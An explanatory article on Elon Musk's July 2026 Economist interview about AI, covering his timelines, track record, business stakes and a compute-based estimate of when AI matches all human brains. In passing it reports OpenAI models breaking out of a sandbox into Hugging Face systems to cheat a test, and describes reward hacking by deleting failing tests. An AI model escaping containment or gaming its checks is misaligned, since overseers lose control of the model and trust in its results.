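# Elon Musk's July 2026 Economist interview on AI: the predictions, the reasoning and the reaction

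## The interview and the moment it was given

In The Economist's video *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes questioned Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk told her that artificial intelligence (AI) may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten. He saw no way to stop AI's advance. He thought the most likely outcome was an abundance so great that money would not matter by 2036.

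Musk is helping to build the future he forecasts. Through SpaceX he controls the social network X, where about 240 million people follow him, and the company that makes the chatbot Grok. He co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and has since fought a losing court battle with its chief executive, Sam Altman. His money helped return Donald Trump to the presidency, and for a while he led DOGE, Trump's drive to cut the federal bureaucracy. In June 2026 he briefly became the world's first trillionaire, according to *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, the Economist article that accompanied the video. On camera, Minton Beddoes described her paper's creed as classical liberalism, with a worry about concentrations of power, and much of her questioning follows from those views.

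### Recording and publication

The two met on Monday 20 July 2026 at Tesla's factory in Texas. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune report, says the interview was recorded on Monday. Basenor's *The Economist's Musk Interview* (2026), a blog post from a shop that sells Tesla accessories, gives the same date and says it was filmed in the factory's main lobby. The blog post cites only a post on X, so the Fortune report is the better evidence. This was Musk's first extended interview since SpaceX went public in June. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* adds that he had cancelled one with CNBC earlier in July.

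The exact day matters because everything Musk said to Minton Beddoes about risk came before a disclosure that OpenAI made later that week, ahead of the interview's publication. OpenAI said two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment with no direct access to the internet. They had then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test.

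On Thursday 23 July The Economist released the full 85-minute video, made for its interview programme, The Insider. Most accounts round the length up to 90 minutes. It released a ten-minute clip the same day, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). In the rest of the clip's title, the magazine states flatly that humans will no longer be in control in ten years, but Musk had only called their staying in control "unlikely". The magazine also published a written article and a cover leader, its unsigned editorial, titled The Economist's *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026). It argues with Musk in the leader, which is a poor source for his exact words.

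### The course of the conversation

| Time in the full video | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0:00–6:28 | Life in 2036: AI, robots, abundance, the end of money |
| 6:28–12:08 | Whether humans stay in control, the risk of catastrophe, whether anyone can stop AI |
| 12:08–16:20 | Safety: rival companies testing each other's models |
| 16:20–21:21 | China's models, chips and electricity |
| 21:21–27:35 | What governments should do, and whether the heads of the AI companies can cooperate |
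| 27:35–41:06 | Jobs, payments to everyone, tax, falling prices |
| 41:06–49:33 | Musk's control of his companies, succession, Mars |
| 49:33–1:01:13 | Starlink (SpaceX's satellite internet service) and Ukraine, Trump, DOGE, foreign aid |
| 1:01:13–1:20:27 | Europe, immigration and the media |
| 1:20:27–1:24:59 | Musk's record as a forecaster, and the singularity |

AI and its economic effects took up the first 41 minutes, a little under half of the interview. The tone then hardened, and the dispute over Europe alone lasted 19 minutes. Towards the end, Minton Beddoes asked whether Musk had more confidence in his forecasts about AI or in those about politics. He answered with dates, saying the AI and robot singularity was ten years away and civil war in Britain probably twenty.

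### The versions of the text

The video is the authoritative source for Musk's exact words, but most people who quote him at length use machine-generated transcripts, which contain mistakes that change the meaning.

Cockatoo, a transcription service, has published a complete, timestamped transcript of The Economist's video, but it does not label the speakers. Near the start, Musk lists what could derail the age of abundance, and Cockatoo's version reads "a massive global pandemic.war or something like that". A second machine transcript, which the site CEOInterviews.AI made from the ten-minute clip, has "global thermonuclear war" at the same point. The second version must be right, since Musk immediately goes on to assume that there is no World War III. The error is small, but anyone relying on Cockatoo would report that Musk made his forecast conditional on there being no pandemic.

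CEOInterviews.AI labels the speakers but sometimes gets them wrong. It attributes to Minton Beddoes the passage where Musk explains that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and accidentally sped up AI as a result. The clip, *Elon Musk on AI*, is also heavily cut. In it, the question about human control comes directly after the talk of abundance. In the full video, more than four minutes separate them, during which Musk predicts that money won't matter and says he hopes AI will have good values. The clip's chapter list includes nothing on jobs, tax or falling prices.

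The written article is the most reliable of the printed texts because professional editors with access to the recording prepared it, but it is short and paraphrases most of what Musk said. Press quotations help with checking, though even careful ones differ slightly. The Economist quotes Musk as ready to set aside personal differences "for the good of the world", while Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the same words followed by "type of thing".

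cnyes' *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋* (2026), on a Chinese-language financial site, prints a Chinese version of the interview followed by what it labels the original English transcript. The English is a condensed rewrite, in sentences Musk did not speak. In it, Minton Beddoes asks when SpaceX will land people on Mars and Musk answers 2028, but the full transcript contains neither the question nor the date. The rewrite also quotes him as saying that China's electricity output could reach three times America's by 2026. He actually guessed four times and gave no year. futurexlab's *イーロン・マスク インタビュー(全文)* (2026) is a Japanese translation, and it discloses that AI made the underlying transcript.

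### Musk's companies and his interest in the forecast

In the interview Musk divided the coming economy into digital intelligence and the robots that let it act on physical things. He owns a large stake in both. Tesla is developing humanoid robots called Optimus, and Basenor describes the Texas factory as increasingly the base for producing them. The Information's *How Elon Musk Is Building the Terafab Team Inside Tesla* (2026) covers Tesla's $55 billion chip project, "Terafab".

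The digital half is part of SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its share sale, records that the company acquired xAI, Musk's AI developer, effective 2 February 2026. xAI had absorbed X the year before. The unit is now called SpaceXAI, and Musk plans to run AI chips in orbiting data centres.

Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that the combined business lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, and another $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its most promising source of revenue was a contract to rent computing power to Anthropic, a rival AI developer, for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, about four-fifths of the group's 2025 revenue. Anthropic was therefore both a competitor and one of Musk's largest customers when he told Minton Beddoes that it was currently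 the leader in AI and spoke warmly of the people there.

SpaceX floated on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* reports that it was the largest flotation in history, with an offer price of $135 and a first trade at $150. Within days the market valued the company at $2.6 trillion. According to The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026), the shares first dropped below the offer price on 15 July, five days before Minton Beddoes interviewed Musk, and by the time the interview appeared the company's value had fallen to $1.6 trillion.

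The shares recovered in the autumn and then slipped again, closing at $134.72 on 30 October (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop*, 2026). They fell below $135 again on 20 November. *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price as Lenders Reportedly Balk* (Moadel, 2026) connects that fall with lenders who reportedly did not want Musk to launch into orbit the chips that secured their loans.

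Outside shareholders can do little about any of this. Each Class B share in SpaceX carries ten votes, and each Class A share carries one. According to the filing, as reported by investingLive (2026), Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares before the flotation, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) cites an amended filing that put his share of the votes after the flotation at more than 82%. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, pointed out in an essay for The Economist that only a vote of the share class Musk controls can remove him, and that buyers of ordinary shares give up the right to bring class actions. Fortune (2026) adds that the company's charter lets Musk run businesses that compete with it.

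Musk defended the arrangement to Minton Beddoes. He said that public markets punish a company for a bad quarter, and that he wants to make investments that pay off in five to ten years or more, such as a Mars base. He also noted that the founders of Google and Meta have voting control of their companies.

So Musk gains if people believe him. Investors who expect AI and robots to do nearly all work have a reason to pay a high price for SpaceX and Tesla, and The Economist's leader says Musk used this vision to justify the valuation at the flotation. The leader also gives what it calls a cynical reading of his fatalism, which is that he can build AI with less oversight if everyone accepts that nobody can stop it. But not all his forecasts help him sell shares. Minton Beddoes told him that a chief executive who says money won't matter in ten years is giving investors an odd reason to buy. Musk's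 self-interest is a reason to check his arguments closely, but they may still be right.

### AI in July 2026, and four terms

Musk said the smartest model on the market that July was Fable, from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. Fable derives from Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first declined to release publicly because it was so good at finding security holes in software. The American government had restricted the technology too, and The Information reported on 1 July that the White House had lifted export controls on Fable. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 the week before the interview. Minton Beddoes called it almost as good as Fable, and Musk said it was getting quite close. OpenAI, Google and xAI had also released new models within the past month. Musk was certain that Anthropic already had something much better that it had not released.

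All of these are *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Musk used the phrase more narrowly in the interview, for a new model far more intelligent than anything before it. Under his safety proposal, rival companies would therefore test only the occasional breakthrough, rather than the several models a month that the usual definition would cover.

*Compute* is the processing power available to AI. Engineers often measure it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations chips perform each second. Compute needs chips and electricity, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit. Musk believes that electricity and cooling are now the limit outside China, which is why he argues for data centres in space. He thinks chips are the limit in China, which has plenty of electricity but cannot buy the newest American chips.

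*Superintelligence* means AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Musk's five-year forecast instead compares AI with the sum of human intelligence, but he did not define that sum or explain how to measure it. A system could outperform the best individual at every task and still fall short of what eight billion people can do together, so AI might reach the two thresholds at different times.

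The *singularity* is a point after which AI-driven change is too fast or too deep to predict. Musk compared it to a black hole, because nobody knows what happens on the other side and it sucks everything in. He uses the word loosely. On the Monday he told Minton Beddoes that the singularity of AI and robots was ten years away. On the Wednesday he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in an X reply to a list of recent AI news that included the Hugging Face attack.

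## What Musk had said about AI before, 2014 to June 2026

Musk had been predicting machines cleverer than people for more than a decade before Minton Beddoes interviewed him, and for most of that time he treated this as bad news. When she called the progress of AI mind-blowing, he replied that it was "pretty much happening as I thought it would", according to the transcript of The Economist's full video. His earlier statements show that his expectations had changed much less than his attitude to them.

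### The warnings

In August 2014 Musk posted that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk’s wildest predictions about the future* (Chirinos, 2022) also records a warning from Musk that year of danger within five to ten years. That period ended in 2024, but Musk had not said what would count as danger, so nobody can judge whether the warning was right. He also called AI the "biggest existential threat" to humankind, which Fortune (2017) quoted to explain his unease about the technology.

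Much of Musk's industry did not share his worry. Metz (2018) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, a New York Times report, that a machine able to outthink humans "still feels like science fiction". Musk said in 2020 that very clever people overlook AI because they cannot imagine a computer as clever as themselves. He was ahead of a lot of informed opinion on the broad direction of the technology, and any judgement of his record should give him credit for that.

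Musk's first response was to help found OpenAI. He told Minton Beddoes that he wanted a counterweight to Google, which had more or less a monopoly on AI at the time. Fortune reported that he had given OpenAI millions of dollars, and quoted its stated aim of putting "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". He was also urging Zuckerberg and Larry Page, of Google's parent company Alphabet, to be careful with their own AI projects. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and became one of its loudest critics.

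Neuralink was another remedy. In 2016, as The Independent recalls, Musk said AI might come to treat people like house pets unless someone found a way to connect brains to computers, and shortly afterwards he announced a company to build the connection. Neuralink did not come up in the Economist interview, but Minton Beddoes reminded him of a similar remark on a podcast with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson about ten years earlier. Musk had told Tyson that he was most terrified of rapid recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable and then uses the added capability to improve itself again. Humans, he had said, would be pet Labradors at best. "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures," Musk replied. He still expected humans to end up as the weaker party, but he no longer sounded frightened of it.

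In 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked AI developers to stop work on advanced systems for six months. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that a year later he was trying to raise billions from investors for xAI, at a valuation of up to $18 billion. When Minton Beddoes raised the letter, he played down his part, saying he was just one of about 500 signatories. He had been blunter on Moonshots, a technology podcast hosted by Peter Diamandis and Dave Blundin. In The Singju Post's (2026) transcript, he says his advice to slow down was pointless because he could be "a spectator or a participant" but could not stop AI, and as a participant he could at least try to steer it.

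His own company's record makes that argument harder to accept. On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted attacks on Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI's staff had to delete most of the posts. Musk presented a new version, Grok 4, the next day. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, accuses Musk of putting speed before safety in his race with Altman. At the presentation Musk wondered aloud whether an intelligence far beyond our own would be bad or good for humanity, and said he thought it would most likely be good. If it wasn't, he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to that too, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also called the pace of progress a little terrifying.

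Minton Beddoes quoted Musk as saying in 2025, on Republican senator Ted Cruz's podcast, that there was a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. Musk did not dispute the quotation but would not repeat the figure.

Nothing in these statements suggests that he had found reasons to think AI was safer. He told Diamandis that he had been "quite pessimistic" and had then "decided to be fatalistic and look on the bright side of life". His reason was that an optimist who is wrong has a better time than a pessimist who is right, and he repeated this at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos a few weeks later. That reason has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, so his cheerfulness in July 2026 is not evidence of an insider's reassessment of the danger.

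### The forecasts

Musk has predicted dates for both AI that is smarter than any single human, which he also calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and AI that is smarter than all humans combined.

He gave the earliest of these forecasts to the New York Times in the summer of 2020. Swarajya's *Artificial Intelligence Will Be Vastly Smarter Than Humans Within Five Years* (2020), published on 28 July, dates the interview to the previous weekend. Musk hedged the forecast a little. The Independent reports that he did not expect everything to "go to hell" within the five years, but did expect things to get "unstable or weird".

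He later became more cautious, since Morris writes that he had been expecting "full" AGI in 2029. In April 2024, speaking on X to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he brought the date forward by about four years. He explained the change partly by an easing shortage of chips. In Morris's paraphrase, he also said that AI would be smarter than every human on earth within five years. He must have meant all humans together, because he had just given a much earlier date for AI overtaking any one person.

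The Moonshots episode came out on 6 January 2026, but Musk must have recorded it a little earlier, because he refers to 2026 as "next year" and Diamandis mentions a survey from mid-December. Musk spoke with Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock at Davos on 22 January. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he gives a date for each yardstick and a later fallback date for the nearer one. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026) quotes him in different words and omits the fallback, so anyone judging his prediction from that report would use a deadline a year too early.

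| Date and venue | Forecast | Implied date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, New York Times | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| April 2024, Tangen interview on X | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Same | AI smarter than all humans within five years | Spring 2029 | Open |
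| December 2025, Moonshots (released January 2026) | "I think we'll hit AGI next year in 2026" | 2026 | Open until 31 December |
| Same | "Confident" that AI will exceed all humans combined by 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| 22 January 2026, Davos | AI that "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and "no later than next year" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
| Same | AI "probably" smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031 | 2030–31 | Open |
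| 20 July 2026, The Economist | AI "may" exceed the sum of human intelligence in "around five years" | About mid-2031 | Open |

Two of these dates have passed. AGIRecord, a small website that logs such predictions, marks the 2020 forecast as wrong on the grounds that the best systems of 2025 beat people on many narrow tests but did not surpass any single human across arbitrary tasks. Boing Boing's *Mashable reviews Elon Musk’s unfulfilled 2025 promises*, which is openly hostile to Musk, also says that AGI failed to appear as he forecast in April 2024. The best evidence is Musk's own statement to Diamandis in December 2025, days before the deadline, that AGI would come the following year.

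His concession is useful because "smarter" is hard to define, and unless the two sides agree on a test beforehand, both can claim to have won. Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and long-standing sceptic, offered to bet Musk $1 million against the 2025 forecast, and another chief executive offered $10 million. Quartz reports that Marcus also objected to the wording, since computers have outdone people at some things for decades. Musk gave a more concrete measure in July 2026, when he told Minton Beddoes that AI was already better at writing software than at least 90% of professional engineers. By his own account, then, AI had still not overtaken the best humans in one of its strongest subjects, with five months of 2026 to go.

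Musk's date for AI overtaking all of humanity has moved less, from about 2029 in his April 2024 forecast to about 2031 in July 2026. He put the event about five years away both times, and also at Davos ("five years from now"), so the date moved back about as fast as time passed. Five years is a round number and Musk was plainly guessing, so the drift may only reflect rounding. He may also have given other dates in the twenty months between the Tangen interview and Moonshots.

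His confidence fell over a much shorter period. He was "confident" in December, said "probably" in January and "may" in July, while the date moved from 2030 towards the middle of 2031. But he grew more confident about the more distant future. When Fink asked him at Davos to look ten or twenty years out, Musk said he did not know what would happen in ten years. Six months later he gave Minton Beddoes a fairly detailed picture of 2036.

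Musk predicts that AI will be smarter than any one person by the end of 2027 at the latest, and smarter than everyone together by 2031. AI must presumably reach the first level before the second, so the 2027 forecast is an early test of the 2031 one. If he has to postpone the first date again, AI will have less time to get from the first level to the second by 2031.

### The batting average

Towards the end of the interview, after the argument about Europe, Minton Beddoes suggested that evidence would decide which of them was right. Musk said he was very good at predicting the future and that his "batting average", a baseball term for a hitter's success rate, was "very high for a human". He said he also suffered from "a Cassandra effect", after the prophetess of Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. He said a "super majority" of what he had said was very accurate and would come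 true, "maybe not exactly in the timing that I thought".

The largest check on this appeared in the New York Times in June 2026, shortly before SpaceX went public. According to a summary by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, *Elon Musk Has Delivered on Few of His Hundreds of Public Business Goals*, by Grind, Ewing and colleagues, reviewed more than 69,000 of his posts and comments from 15 years. It found 602 business goals with a deadline, covering Tesla, SpaceX, X, xAI, Neuralink and the tunnelling firm The Boring Company. Musk met 19% of them on time and another 35% late or not at all. A third could not be verified, either because his companies gave no update or because the goal was too vague, and 13% had deadlines still to come.

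The 19% figure understates his record because it includes goals that were too vague to score or not yet due. He met about 35% of the rest on time, which is still far short of a supermajority.

He may also be getting worse at meeting his goals. FlowingData (2026), describing the same tally, says that Musk has made more promises over the years, while the number he achieves each year has barely changed in the past five years and the misses appear to be rising. NDTV says he completed nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015 and met fewer than half of his 2020 goals on schedule. The two figures may not be comparable, since a goal can be completed late.

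Greenberg and M. found a similar result with a smaller sample in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* They collected predictions from X, news stories and interviews, and kept the 43 whose deadline had passed, leaving out trivial ones and those Musk could easily fulfil himself. Seven (16%) came true on time, including two of the 17 about Tesla and cars and two of the ten about SpaceX. Only one prediction was about AI, and it failed. They admit that they may have missed successes, since journalists may write more about Musk's failures, and they published their spreadsheet so that others could correct it.

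They also found that Musk had set himself a standard in 2024, when he wrote that he generally aims for the date he has an even chance of meeting, so half his predictions should come early and half late. If each of the 43 predictions had an even chance of being met, seven or fewer would be met about once in 220,000 tries. That calculation treats the predictions as independent, but forecasts about the same product tend to fail together. Even so, the gap between 16% and 50% is too wide to blame on bad luck, and it shows that his dates are systematically too early.

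Musk plays down his lateness. SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?* quotes him at a Tesla event in 2019: "Sometimes I'm not on time. But I get it done." Self-driving cars are the best test of this defence. Greenberg and M. quote him in 2014 as confident that within a year a Tesla could drive a whole motorway journey without the driver touching any controls. In 2019 he was "very confident" that robotaxis would arrive the next year, and the goal was to have a million fully self-driving Teslas on the road by 2020.

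Tesla started a limited robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. It ran its first public rides there without a safety monitor in the car on 22 January 2026. The same day, Musk said at Davos that self-driving was "essentially a solved problem" and that the service would be "very, very widespread" in America by the end of the year. By November Tesla was running driverless cars in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and they had covered about 3.3 million miles unsupervised. People who buy a Tesla still have to supervise it. The robotaxis Musk predicted now exist, but they arrived more than five years late and in far smaller numbers than the million he promised.

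He has better examples in Starlink and reusable rockets. Diamandis recalled that the rest of the space industry dismissed Starlink, which now has some 9,000 satellites, and doubted that a rocket could land and fly again, which Falcon 9 boosters have done more than 500 times. Critics can also be careless with his predictions. Boing Boing treats his 2011 prediction of a man on Mars within ten years as a plain failure, but according to NDTV, he added at the time that the worst case was 15 to 20 years, which runs until 2031. In December 2025 he told Diamandis that a Mars flight in 2026 would be a long shot and something of a distraction.

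The New York Times figures, at least as NDTV reports them, count late and abandoned goals together, so they do not show how often Musk is merely late. For two-thirds of the checkable goals to have come true eventually, about half of that group would have to have come true after the deadline, which is possible. Hudson Labs (2026) covers 151 predictions Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. It records the eventual date of each outcome as well as whether he met the deadline, and allows for results such as "partly" and a qualified yes.

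This defence has a logical problem, however. As Greenberg and M. point out, a prediction with no deadline can never be false, because it is always either true or not true yet. If Musk may drop the date whenever it passes, his record can only improve. He also told Minton Beddoes that his predictions would come to pass "unless there's some change in direction", which excuses most other misses. The date is also a large part of the claim about AI. Plenty of people accept that machines will overtake humanity some day, but a government or a worker would act very differently if that day were five years away rather than thirty. Musk also cannot "get it done" in the same way with AI. He can keep putting money and engineers into a late rocket until it flies, but whether AI surpasses humanity by 2031 depends on the whole field.

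None of the tallies tests Musk's boast that he sees the future better than most people, which would require other people's forecasts on the same questions. Greenberg and M. compare forecasting to archery, where hitting 16% of shots is dreadful at ten feet but superb from a galloping horse. Musk forecasts hard things, and he may well beat the average person at them. The figures do, however, rule out treating his dates as having a 50% chance of being right.

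The Economist opens its article by comparing Musk to Cassandra, whom nobody listened to, but Greenberg and M. suggest that he may be the most listened-to forecaster in the world. The Economist takes his predictions seriously mainly because he has the power to shape what happens.

Musk also told Minton Beddoes that many people had foreseen the progress of AI, and that Ray Kurzweil's predictions had been "remarkably accurate". Kurzweil, an American inventor, did much to popularise the idea of the singularity. His best-known dates are 2029 for AI that matches human intelligence and 2045 for the singularity. Neither date has arrived, so neither prediction can yet be called accurate. Musk did not name a prediction that had come true, and Minton Beddoes did not ask for one.

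They do not fit Musk's own dates very well either. He used to share Kurzweil's date of 2029, but since April 2024 he has predicted that AI will be smarter than any one human two to four years before then. The singularity he described to Minton Beddoes was ten years away, nine years before Kurzweil's. On Moonshots, Diamandis seems to complain that Kurzweil puts the singularity much too far out, though the line is garbled in the transcript. He asked Musk for his own timeline, and Musk replied that they were already in the singularity.

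## The claim that AI will exceed all human intelligence in about five years

Musk made this forecast about a minute into the interview. Minton Beddoes asked what the world would be like in ten years, and he said he expected AI to be "far greater" than the sum of human intelligence by then. He added, "I think AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years." When she repeated the number, he said, "Roughly five years is my guess." The transcripts of the clip, *Elon Musk on AI*, and The Economist's full video match on these words, apart from a stumble over "about".

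Musk hedged four times, with "may", "around", "roughly" and "my guess". The Economist's own article drops some of this hedging by having AI pass humanity "within five years", which makes his central estimate an upper limit. Bersin's *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years* quotes the passage but leaves out "Roughly five years is my guess" without marking the omission.

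Bersin's shortened quotation also omits the "So" at the start of Musk's next sentence, "So there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans". Musk added, "apart from being human, perhaps". By saying "So", Musk presented a claim about tasks as if it followed from his claim about total intelligence.

### What the "sum" could mean

The forecast has at least three readings. The *processing reading* is that all AI chips combined will perform more computation than all human brains combined. The *task reading* is that AI will do every task better than any person can. The *collective reading* is that AI will achieve more than all of humanity working together through universities, companies and the division of labour.

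Musk starts with a total, which fits the processing reading best, and ends with the task reading. Neither reading implies the other. Enough pocket calculators could do more arithmetic than all humans combined, but they couldn't write a letter. A very efficient AI could outperform every person at every task while using far less computation than eight billion brains.

Musk's other interviews in the past year suggest that he does think of intelligence as something that can be added up. In Patel's February 2026 podcast interview, *Elon Musk*, he asks how many "petawatts of intelligence" will be silicon and how many biological. He guesses that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in "five or six years", and that the human share will eventually fall below 1%. On the Moonshots podcast, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he calls the brain "a biological computer" with a certain number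 of neurons and a certain efficiency.

Watts are a poor unit for comparing AI with human intelligence. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so all the brains on Earth use roughly 170 gigawatts, and a petawatt is about 6,000 times that. Patel put the world's AI at 20 to 25 gigawatts. By this measure, AI would pass humanity after growing about sevenfold, but only because chips are much less efficient than brains. Musk was speaking loosely, and operations per second would be a fairer comparison.

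### From software to everything

One of the two kinds of evidence Musk gave Minton Beddoes was the pace of news. He said AI did something new "almost with every passing week", and later that there were sometimes several breakthroughs a day and he had lost track of the previous week's. This is evidence that AI is advancing quickly, but he never said how far it still had to go.

The other was software. He said AI was ahead of at least 90% of professional engineers and would soon beat 99%, after which there would be "just no way to compete". He called this stage "Stockfish level", after a free chess program that he thinks could beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, while running on a phone. When Minton Beddoes asked about work beyond software, Musk said the same applied to everything.

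Musk cited no test for the 90% figure, and the interviewer did not ask for one. His bigger leap is from chess to "everything". Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from who won. Programmers can get some of the same feedback by running code against tests. A head teacher or a diplomat may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, and people may still disagree about it.

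Patel pressed Musk on a related problem in February. Developers train models by rewarding them when a checker accepts their answer, and a model can learn to fool the checker, for instance by deleting a test that its code would fail. Engineers call this reward hacking. Patel worried that people will stop catching it once they can no longer understand the work. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel pointed out that an AI could get the physics right and still mislead people about what it had done. Musk agreed that developers need tools for looking inside a model to find where its thinking went wrong. His answer works well for rockets but is much weaker for jobs in which failure is less obvious.

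Chess is also unusual because adding people helps so little. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each move in an online game. A program that can beat the best player can therefore probably beat everyone together, so the task reading and the collective one differ little in chess. They differ much more in most serious work, such as designing and building an airliner, which no individual could do but thousands of specialists do routinely.

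Musk had made a broader claim on Moonshots, where he said AI could probably already do half or more of all white-collar jobs and that inertia was keeping people in them. Dave Blundin, a co-host of the show, said he had tried to design a circuit with AI a couple of weeks earlier and that it was "not happening yet". Musk replied that it would happen "very soon".

### A calculation Musk did not make

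Musk did not explain to Minton Beddoes or Patel how he arrived at five years. If the claim is about processing, it can at least be checked with arithmetic, though the calculation below is not Musk's.

An estimate of humanity's total computing power starts with a figure for one brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. His estimates from the brain's mechanisms, such as the number of signals crossing its synapses, ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 8.3 billion people gives a total of 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

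The figures for AI come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's chips. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (FLOP/s) at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The institute's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. That is 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or about 0.4% of the human total.

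If AI compute keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time until it draws level is

t = d × log₂(H / I)

where H is the human total, I is the installed AI compute and d is the doubling time. H is about 260 times I, and the base-2 logarithm of 260 is about 8, so AI compute has to double eight times.

Epoch AI recently put the doubling time at seven months, using chip sales since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a newer estimate by Josh You, puts it at nine. It uses sales since 2024, which leaves out the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year. Both estimates measure chips sold each quarter rather than the total stock, but when sales grow at a steady rate, the stock soon grows at the same rate. The table counts from the end of 2025.

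| Estimate for one brain | All human brains | Doublings needed | Date if d = 7 months | Date if d = 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10²² | 1.4 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 | September 2030 | January 2032 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 14.7 | July 2034 | January 2037 |

Musk's date, about mid-2031, falls between the two central results. His guess is therefore a reasonable extrapolation if his claim is read as being about processing, whether or not he arrived at it this way.

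However, estimates for the brain are very uncertain. Moving from the lowest to the highest shifts the date by nearly eight years at the faster pace and by ten at the slower one. On the lowest estimate, AI would already have overtaken humanity in October 2026.

Errors in counting chips affect the dates much less. Using the 20 million sold instead of the 16 million running brings the date forward by two or three months. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's count of more than 60 very large sites in July 2026, which together equal about 12 million H100s, or some 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, which is probably too high because some of the sites are unfinished. Even that total gives dates of May 2030 and June 2031, only a few months earlier than the central ones in the table.

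### Why equal compute is not equal intelligence

By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 does as much processing as two brains. Nvidia began selling the chip in 2022, and its price is about $25,000, according to Epoch AI's data. If equal processing meant equal intelligence, one H100 should have outperformed a person four years ago.

The same goes for large collections of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which equals about 3.4 million brains. Musk was then predicting AGI for the following year, so he did not think those chips had yet matched one person.

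The software is missing. Carlsmith made it a condition of his estimate and warned that it might be very hard to create. Epoch AI also cautions that its hardware figures use chips' theoretical performance, which can differ from their real performance.

Better software and system design can also make the date earlier. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li measured how much work the world's chips could do when running AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, eight doublings would take less than four years. This is weak evidence for 2029 because it covers only one year and one type of work, but it shows that counting operations can miss much of the progress.

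The world's AI compute isn't all available for a single purpose, and human brainpower is at least as divided. Epoch AI thinks the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI splits its share about equally between research and serving around a billion users.

### Electricity, chips and data centres in orbit

The calculation assumes that compute can double eight more times, but Musk thinks a shortage of electricity is already limiting its growth outside China.

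On the central estimate, matching all human brains with Nvidia's GB300 chips would take about 5,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, or ten times the average electricity use of the United States. The estimate is that all human brains equal about 4.2 billion H100s. By Epoch AI's data, the processor in a GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s. Musk told Patel that 330,000 GB300s need roughly a gigawatt, including networking, cooling on the hottest day and spare generators.

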